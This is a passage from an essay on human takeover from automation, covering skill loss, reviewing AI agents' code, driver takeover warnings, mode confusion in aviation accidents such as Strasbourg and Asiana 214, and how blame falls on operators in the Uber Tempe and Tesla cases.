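### The hardest cases and the least practice

Four decades before these recordings, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why taking over might be hard for people who had once been good at the job. She was writing mainly about chemical and power plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the work as they can, then leave the operators with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to include dealing with abnormal situations.

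Operators get little practice at taking control when automation usually runs the process. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-judged adjustments, but that skill fades without use. Someone who has only watched for months may overcorrect, making the process swing above and below its target. They may also be unable to tell whether a fault in the plant or their own handling is causing the swings. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so they need more skill and fewer distractions than usual, but they are likely to have the opposite.

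Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not be able to learn it that way.

Even an expert with fresh skills needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up predictions and half-made decisions that they couldn't have read off the instruments in a few seconds. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation starts without these. Watching more carefully is only a partial remedy, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

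Endsley and Kiris tested the loss of awareness in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made the system fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the program was working. They probably lost awareness because they had moved from working things out to passively receiving the program's answers.

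In the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled, more automation tended to go with better performance on routine work, but with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the work by hand. They ranked the systems in each experiment from less to more automated and compared that order with how well people performed. On their scale, +1 means that more automation always went with better results, and −1 that it always went with worse ones. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for manual work after a breakdown. Only nine of the experiments tested such breakdowns.

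The trade-off was steepest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this change, the averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure comes from at most six experiments, so its exact size means little. But its direction fits the navigation study, because people who still choose the actions have a reason to keep track of the situation.

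Jamieson and Skraaning dispute this trade-off for complex work, arguing that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. Studies of driving provide some support for the trade-off outside the control room. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who did other tasks had worse situation awareness with automation than in manual driving, whether the automation controlled only speed or also steered. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier results on drivers' workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

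There is stronger evidence that people lose awareness of the situation than that they lose skill. An experiment can show a loss of awareness in an afternoon, but Bainbridge's argument about skill concerns months and years.

### The cost of switching often

A system that hands over control more often gives people more practice, but it also makes them catch up more often. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to understand a robot's situation each time they take over. They spend 20 seconds catching up if they control it once for ten minutes, but 200 seconds if they control it ten times for a minute each. They also have to leave some other task ten times and find their place in it again.

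This cost limits how many robots one person can supervise. Robotics researchers use the term "neglect tolerance" for how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Suppose this is 240 seconds, and each intervention takes 60 seconds: 20 to catch up and 40 to solve the problem. The operator can deal with four other robots while the first works alone, which gives a simple upper limit:

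240 / 60 + 1 = 5 robots

If catching up takes 60 seconds instead of 20, each intervention takes 100 seconds and the limit falls to three robots. Both limits assume that the robots need help one after another, with no overlap. In practice two will sometimes need help at once, and an operator at the limit has no spare time to make up the delay.

Using neglect tolerance to decide how many robots to assign creates a further problem. A better robot can work alone for longer, so a manager may give the operator more of them. The operator then sees each one less often and knows less about what it has been doing. By the time one needs help, catching up may take much longer than it did when the manager worked out the limit. Neglect tolerance also measures the robot's performance, while the tracing condition depends on the operator's understanding. A robot can do acceptable work for hours while its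 supervisor gradually loses the ability to judge it.

### Reviewing an AI agent's work

Software engineers who take over from an AI agent usually have more time than drivers do. Unless the agent was changing a live system, they can read the unfinished code before acting, and this reading is the main burden of the handover.

Suppose an agent writes a 400-line change in ten minutes, and an engineer can carefully review 200 lines an hour. The review takes two hours, enough time for the agent to write 12 more changes of the same size. The engineer can let the work pile up, ask for less of it, or start skimming. Skimming is the tempting choice because the engineer still formally approves every change, and an approval doesn't show how closely they looked.

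Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them, only judge whether the results look acceptable. To check the details, the person would need the computer to use methods and a speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. Bainbridge also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made the overall result worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

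An unfinished task is harder to take over than a finished one. If an agent gets stuck after changing seven of ten files, the engineer needs to know what it changed, what it tried and abandoned, which tests now pass, and what it assumed about the remaining files. A complete log of its commands contains much of this, but the engineer still has to interpret it, just as the operators in Bainbridge's control rooms built up an interpretation of the instrument readings before their shift. A short note listing the agent's assumptions and the problem that stopped it would probably help the engineer more than a thousand lines of log, provided the note is accurate.

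*AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post by a software practitioner, applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor AI agents doing office work. The comparison is plausible, particularly for skill. Engineers who learned by writing code can draw on that experience when they review an agent's code, while people who start their careers as reviewers may have much less to draw on. But an analogy with process plants can't show how quickly programmers lose their skills, or which skills they lose.

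### Making handovers easier

The simplest way to help a driver take over is to give an earlier warning. Liang and colleagues divide the warning time into the time the driver needs to take over and a buffer in which to act. In the studies they examined that recommended a warning time, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds and left a buffer of 6.00 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels about 312 metres in those 8.65 seconds. One experiment compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, and four was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' limit.

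Some cars give far less time. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars that were drifting out of their lanes requested a takeover only about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver who waits for the request has almost no time to take over.

Warnings can also come too early. Drivers who can see nothing wrong may dismiss a request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the warning gets longer but eventually get worse again. They recommend that cars predict how long each driver will need and adjust the warning to match. This could help a driver who is holding a phone. But takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a warning based on the average will be too short for the drivers who need the most time.

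A staged handover deals with this by not giving the driver everything at once. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index* describes a version that first calculates the time available:

time available = (distance to hazard − minimum safe distance) / speed

The system then compares this with the time the driver needs to react, take hold of the controls and stabilise the car. If the hazard is 361 metres away, the minimum safe distance is 60 metres and the car is travelling at 130 km/h, the driver has about 8.3 seconds. If they need nine, the system strengthens the warning and starts to brake or otherwise reduce the danger itself. This keeps the driver from regaining authority much sooner than the ability to use it, but it relies on a good estimate of how long the driver needs. The road recordings support this approach indirectly. The danger often peaked after the driver took over, so Wang and Zhou argue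 that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing it while the driver's braking takes effect.

Practice helps too, at least in the short term. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, but many did both in the same session, so they may have been expecting the second. Drivers who could anticipate a request were about half a second faster. Practice also can't remove every difference between people. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory was the strongest predictor of collisions during takeovers, followed by hand-eye coordination and then driving experience.

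To keep operators skilled, Bainbridge suggested letting them run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Because a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

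Continuous shared control is meant to avoid sudden handovers by keeping the person involved throughout. Results from Endsley and Kiris, and from Onnasch and colleagues, support leaving people some part in choosing actions. Drivers of partially automated cars also take over faster. With other conditions held equal, Zhang and colleagues' statistical model estimates an average of 1.62 seconds, compared with 2.15 at higher levels of automation. The drawback is that the person has to keep working and may sometimes have to steer against the machine, as in the motorcyclist experiment.

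None of these measures helps if the emergency is over before a person can react. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She concluded that engineers shouldn't build the system if they couldn't achieve this and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

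## Mode confusion

Earlier warnings and more practice help only drivers who know which tasks are theirs. An alert, quick driver with both hands near the wheel can still leave the steering to a car that stopped steering ten seconds ago. This driver doesn't know there is anything to take over, so takeover times don't capture the problem.

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does by itself and how it responds to its user. Every autonomy level is a mode, though one level can contain several modes. A mode error occurs when a user takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which level the machine is in, and it can last for an hour without causing an error.

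Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, uses "automation surprise" for any case in which a system behaves differently from what its operator expects. Operators can be surprised even when they know the mode, if they misunderstand what the machine does in it. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that gives the same input different meanings in different modes, so it is neither simply human error nor a machine failure.

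### Why extra levels are hard to follow

A system with two autonomy levels has two possible transitions, one in each direction. Three levels allow six, and five allow 20. Designers can rule some of these out, but each remaining transition may have several triggers. The number of transitions grows faster when a user can switch functions separately. Three functions that can each be on or off give eight combinations and 56 possible transitions.

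Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner mode called "open descent", which sets the engines to idle and ignores altitude limits that the pilots have programmed. One of the three ways to activate it was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous one. In their account of a crash at Bangalore, the pilot did this without realising that the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its earlier target. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

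Changes that the machine makes by itself are even harder to notice. Pilots check the mode display when they expect a change rather than continuously, so they have no particular reason to look when an unexpected change occurs. If a machine changes its own mode, the user can err by doing nothing, whereas older devices changed mode only on command, so the user had to do something wrong to cause harm.

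### Experienced pilots and their automation

Sarter and Woods studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can follow a programmed route from take-off to landing. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. The respondents had flown this type of aircraft for an average of 944 hours, yet about two-thirds agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 45% agreed that they didn't understand some of its modes and features. Pilots who had trouble with the system may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole.

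The pilots' descriptions of particular incidents are more informative. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilots hadn't commanded. Most often, a pilot had told the aircraft to climb or descend at a fixed rate, its speed had drifted outside the target range, and the system had switched to a mode that protected the speed. This safety feature surprised pilots because it could dramatically change the rate of climb or descent.

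Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews in training, then designed a one-hour simulated flight to test the difficulties they had found. Twenty pilots flew it, 14 with considerable experience of the aircraft and six near the end of their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route.

Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, would push the levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back, so the pilot had to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

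These pilots were only describing what they would do. In a real attempt, some might have felt the levers move and corrected the mistake, so the result doesn't mean that 80% of real attempts would fail. It does show that experience doesn't fully prevent such mistakes. The experienced pilots had about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, whereas the participants in the firefighting experiment, nearly half of whom missed a large difference between two agents, had spent only 15 minutes with each. Some pilots could explain the system correctly afterwards but hadn't used that knowledge when they needed it.

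The studies are more than 30 years old, and cockpits have changed. Barshi, citing research from 1989 to 2024, says aviation still struggles with the supervisory role and the surprises it brings.

### Air Inter Flight 148

On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg at night and in cloud, with 96 people on board. The crew had planned a different approach and changed plans late. As the final descent began, they used the autopilot to set how steeply the aircraft would descend. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 2,620 feet, killing 87 people.

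On the A320, pilots used the same control and display window to set either a descent angle in degrees or a vertical speed in feet per minute, depending on the mode. Adenot and Nehme explain in *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis* that the planned angle was 3.3 degrees, which would have meant descending at about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. The captain may have dialled 3.3 without noticing that the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, or he may have intended to use that mode but entered the angle from his briefing out of habit.

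Investigators never established which of these happened, if either did. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) sets out three preferred scenarios. In two, the crew misread the mode or the value. In the third, which the commission considered very improbable, the crew chose correctly and a computer fault changed the value.

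In all three, the pilots did not notice the steep descent. They were concentrating on lining up with the runway. About 15 seconds before impact the captain remarked that "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend", but neither pilot tried to stop the descent, and the autopilot was still flying the aircraft. The captain had about 160 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot about 60. According to Flight International, the airline had chosen not to fit a ground-proximity warning system because such systems produced many false alarms.

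The commission found that pilots training on the A320 often made this kind of error, but it couldn't prove that the layout of the controls had caused this one. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, the commission concluded that the design could have contributed. Airbus has since changed the interface.

### Asiana Flight 214

*Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes how the crew of a Boeing 777 lost automatic speed control without realising it. The aircraft was too high as it approached San Francisco in good visibility on 6 July 2013. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change". The altitude set in the autopilot was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers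 back to idle. This put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it doesn't control speed.

None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change. At 500 feet the speed was right, but it was falling quickly and the engines were still idling. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away. It struck a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

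Mode confusion was only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, failing to monitor the airspeed and reacting late. Their displays showed the airspeed throughout, and checking it would have revealed the problem even if they had known nothing about "hold". But the NTSB found that the automation's complexity, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, had made a mode error more likely.

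Other pilots didn't understand this feature either. FlightGlobal reported that a US government test pilot who had flown a Boeing 787 with a similar autothrottle told investigators he hadn't understood it. The head of training at a large 777 operator doubted that it was widely known. A later Informa Markets column describes a United Airlines 777 captain who still got a question about it wrong four years after the crash.

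How to restore automatic speed control was also not obvious. AIN's *Asiana 214* explains that switching off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, would have reset the autothrottle. The crew never had both off at the same time. According to the broadcaster KQED, Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have maintained a safe speed even in "hold".

### Confusion in cars

A car can offer several autonomy levels that give the driver very different duties. If the car is at SAE Level 2, where the driver must watch the road, but the driver believes it is at Level 3, nobody may be watching properly.

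The MIT AgeLab reported confusion among consumers about cars' abilities, a problem related to mode confusion but distinct from it. A driver may know that a system is switched on but wrongly believe that it can detect every obstacle. Another may understand every level in the manual but miss the moment when the car changes from one to another. A questionnaire about a car's abilities can identify the first driver. To find the second, researchers would have to ask drivers during a journey what the car is doing and compare their answers with the car's records.

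### Searching for disagreements in advance

Designers can look for possible mode confusion before anyone uses the system. They describe the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them, and describe the user's mental model (what the user thinks the machine does) the same way. A program then runs every possible sequence of events through both descriptions and looks for any point where they differ.

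A hypothetical car has three states. In "manual" the driver controls speed and steering, in "full assistance" the car controls both, and in "speed only" the car controls speed while the driver steers. A button turns on full assistance, and the brake returns the car to manual. If the lane markings disappear, the car silently drops from full assistance to speed only, and if they return, it silently starts steering again. The driver knows about the button and the brake but does not know that "speed only" exists.

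| Event | Car's state | Driver's belief | Do they agree about who steers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey starts | Manual | Manual | Yes |
| Driver presses the button | Full assistance | Full assistance | Yes |
| Lane markings disappear | Speed only | Full assistance | No |

After only two events, the search reaches a state in which nobody is steering. If the designers add a warning when the car stops steering, and the driver learns what it means, the search no longer finds this problem but finds another. When the markings return, the car steers again while the driver believes that they alone are steering. If the designers also require a button press before the car resumes steering, the car and the driver can reach only three combined states, and the driver is right about who is steering in all of them.

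Rushby applied this method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain had instructed the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Near that height, the autopilot entered its levelling-off mode, which cancelled the instruction to stop there. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, leaving nothing to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed its assigned height. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The instruction had been active until the autopilot cancelled it, and the only sign of the cancellation was that a label on the display had gone blank.

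In Rushby's model of the pilot, an instruction to stop at a given height remains active until the aircraft gets there or the pilot cancels it. The program found the captain's sequence of events in 0.24 seconds. Rushby then tried a repair that other researchers had proposed after examining the design by hand. The program found that under the repaired design, pressing the button to hold the current altitude would also cancel the instruction. Another change exposed a third disagreement, and the program found none after a further correction.

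A sensible repair introduced a new problem even in a very small model, which is a good reason to automate the search. The final version had only seven states, while search programs routinely handle tens of millions. Rushby didn't claim that his model matched the real autopilot.

The results also depend on the assumed mental model. Researchers can't observe a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby suggests basing it on training materials and expert advice. The method can't be used to predict whether a tired pilot will remember the right model or notice a warning. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with simulation to use the strengths of both.

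A display can also omit information that operators need. Rushby cites Degani and Heymann's description of such a problem in an autopilot then in service. In these cases, even a careful operator may be unable to predict what an action will do.

### Which remedies help

Sarter and Woods suggest reducing the number and complexity of modes. This removes opportunities for confusion, but also some of the flexibility that variable autonomy is meant to provide. Fewer modes can also make each change larger. If the invented car had no "speed only" state, losing the lane markings would return steering and speed to the driver at once.

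A clearer display helps if people look at it. In the Asiana cockpit, the word "hold" appeared in green in front of each pilot, but the pilot flying didn't see it (HindSight, 2014). Rushby tested a forgetful pilot who checks an indicator light before every action, and found no surprises after any action. But the light wouldn't help a pilot who does nothing because they believe the automation is controlling the speed. A change that gives a person new duties therefore needs a signal that attracts their attention, such as a sound or vibration.

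Asking the user to confirm a mode change works best when the change can wait. A car could reasonably require confirmation before it starts steering, but if it can no longer detect the lane, it can't wait for an answer before it stops steering. In that case it should announce the change and, where possible, slow down. Drivers would also start to dismiss confirmation requests if they came often, as Ana would with reminders about her platoon setting.

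Banning unannounced mode changes has fewer drawbacks than banning automatic ones. The 737's automatic mode change could prevent a dangerous loss of speed, so removing it might do more harm than good. Announcing it would keep the protection and give the pilot a reason to check what had changed. But too many announcements would compete for attention, so designers would have to prioritize changes that affect what the person must do.

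Training has to include unusual situations, since the pilots in the simulator managed routine tasks well. It also has to be updated when the system changes. Rushby proposes testing a mental model of one aircraft against the behaviour of another to find what pilots need to relearn when they switch. A manufacturer could do the same before a software update by comparing what users learned about the old version with what the new one does.

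## Who is blamed when control has just passed to a human

When a handover ends in an accident, the person who has just taken over is usually the easiest to identify. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that blame tends to fall on that person even when many others shaped what the system did. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

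Elish, an anthropologist, wrote mainly about how the press and the public assign blame, though she expected public opinion to affect official reports and legal decisions too. A company might create a moral crumple zone on purpose by using an operator as a shield, but one can also arise unplanned because an interface hid a fault or because reporters wrote their stories before anyone had studied the software.

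### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On 28 March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a blocked pipe when they accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Someone had closed the valves for the backup supply during a test two days earlier and not reopened them, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

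The operators had to infer the amount of cooling water from a tank that stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant's organisation, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

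Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. She objects that this story left out the designers of the control room and the managers, who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the same pipe.

Air France Flight 447 is closer to a handover. In 2009 it was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the two junior pilots raised it. The other tried to correct this, but neither could feel through the controls what his colleague was doing.

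The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators attributed the crash to the crew's responses, their training and how the aircraft presented information. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

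Elish's evidence about the public reaction is a selection of headlines and quotations. It shows that some coverage focused too narrowly on blaming operators, but not how often this happens.

### How a handover shifts the blame

US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the aircraft still crashes, the autopilot has met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Elish points out that no certificate covers how the pilot and autopilot work together.

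The same thing could happen on the road. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a stationary lorry 111 metres ahead and sounds an alarm. The brakes can slow the car by eight metres per second every second.

| Seconds after the alarm | Event | In control, according to the car's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car sounds the alarm | Car |
| 1.0 | The driver grabs the wheel, which switches the automation off | Driver |
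| 2.3 | The last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time | Driver |
| 3.0 | The driver realises that the lorry isn't moving, and brakes | Driver |
| 4.2 | The car hits the lorry at about 65 km/h | Driver |

The log correctly shows that the driver had control at 2.3 seconds, when braking would still have worked. But the driver didn't yet know what to brake for, and needed two seconds after the handover to regain the ability to respond. An investigator who relied on the log would blame the driver and might never ask why the alarm came so late.

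Flight 447 fits this pattern only partly. Its pilots had more than four minutes, and Elish agrees that this should have been enough for a fairly simple recovery. They had too little practice and clear information, which a slightly earlier alarm would not have given them.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's own data:

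| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
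| 1.2 | 43.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second pause in braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the software off |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause needless violent braking. It relied on the operator to handle a real emergency during the pause, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

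Vasquez was not watching the road. An in-car camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She last looked down for about five seconds, and looked up about one second before impact. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job, but the tablet's log showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

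The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. On the stricter estimate, the driver had to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend. That is shorter than the 2.72-second average takeover time Zhang and colleagues found, but longer than the 1.62 seconds their model predicts for drivers of partially automated cars, who should already be watching the road. An attentive operator could probably have stopped in time, but with little time to spare.

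Uber had removed several other safeguards. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers rarely checked the camera recordings, and it had no safety department.

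The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of precautions against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal.

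In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

Vasquez technically had control of the car when it hit Herzberg, because she had taken the wheel 0.02 seconds earlier, about 35 centimetres before the point of impact. But the case against her concerned the preceding minutes, when the software was driving and she was supposed to be watching. The Tempe accident is therefore a poor example of blame for a last-second handover, even though it is one of the best-known accidents in this debate.

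### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault between parties, which a criminal court deciding one person's guilt cannot do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. He hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

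In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67% responsible (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

The parties disagree about whether an agreement they made before the trial reduces that total. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla thought the agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation. That would limit them to $129 million, and Tesla would owe $172 million in all. The plaintiffs said the limit was a multiple of the full compensation, which was also $129 million. Three times that is $387 million, so on their reading the award stands.

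Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence at trial "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

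The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that defects in the car contributed to the crash and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

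The verdict is evidence against any general claim that the nearest human takes all the blame. McGee was looking for his phone, much as Vasquez was looking at hers, and the jury assigned him twice as much fault as Tesla. But it still held Tesla partly responsible and imposed heavy punitive damages. An appeal court could change that result, and one jury's verdict is weak evidence of what others would decide.

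### Experiments on blame

Real accidents differ in too many ways to show how a human's presence affects blame, so Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. The secondary driver either made a bad intervention or failed to make a necessary one. This design let the researchers keep the behaviour the same and change only whether a human or a machine was responsible for it.

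People blamed a machine less when it shared control of a car with a human than when machines filled both roles, although the machine's behaviour was identical. In a second study, the machine's average blame rating was 75.56 in a fully autonomous car and significantly lower in every version with shared control. Higher expectations of humans did not seem to explain why participants blamed them. After a missed intervention, participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, and those ratings did not explain how they assigned blame.

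The presence of a human did reduce the blame placed on the machine, as Elish argues. But a fall in the machine's rating can't establish Elish's further claim that the human gets more blame than they deserve. A person who misses a chance to intervene may deserve some blame, depending on whether they had time to act. The high rating for the fully autonomous car counts against the idea that people are generally unwilling to blame machines.

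More worryingly for users, participants gave some blame even to the passenger of a fully autonomous car, who had no part in driving it. The researchers suggest that people may see passengers as accepting some responsibility just by getting in. In the 2026 experiment *Don't blame me*, people held an overseer about equally responsible whether the system offered two options or six. In both experiments, participants seem to have judged responsibility more by a person's role than by their actual power.

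### When it is fair to blame the human

There are good reasons to blame Vasquez, even if everything Elish wrote about Uber is true. She had agreed to watch the road, Uber had trained her for the job and prohibited phone use, and she could have looked up at any time.

The judgement would change if the operator had been looking at Uber's tablet, which still seemed possible when Elish was writing. Uber had given one person the jobs of watching the road and recording events on a screen, so she would have been looking away because her employer required it. The judgement would also change if she had been watching the road but her attention had drifted after half an hour in which nothing happened. The NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and become worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable, so blaming her would be close to blaming her for a limitation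 that people generally share.

The NTSB also called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency. That is a reason to blame Uber, which should have expected some operators to stop watching and had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. It is a much weaker excuse for Vasquez, because an employee can still be at fault for misconduct that her employer should have predicted and prevented.

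Moral blame doesn't have to add up to 100 percent, as a jury's allocation of fault does, so neither Vasquez nor Uber is less to blame because the other also failed. The more convincing complaint about Tempe is therefore that only Vasquez was prosecuted, although Uber's decisions had left the car dependent on one person's attention.

Elish's idea can excuse too much if every human who shares a road or a task with a machine counts as a crumple zone. She applies it to drivers who rear-ended Google's test cars, suggesting that the cars may have driven more cautiously than people expected. But those drivers controlled their own following distance. Uber's cars had a similar record, with 25 rear-end collisions among 37 crashes and incidents in about 18 months. This pattern is a good reason to examine how the cars brake, but it doesn't excuse every driver who followed too closely.

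Elish limits her claim with a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer when the story became public. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after highly publicised accidents, before such inquiries have taken place. She also contrasts the technicians with the operators at Three Mile Island, who knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. She doesn't provide a way to decide how much blame an operator deserves, which requires knowing what the person could have done and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do it.

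### Whether tracing prevents crumple zones

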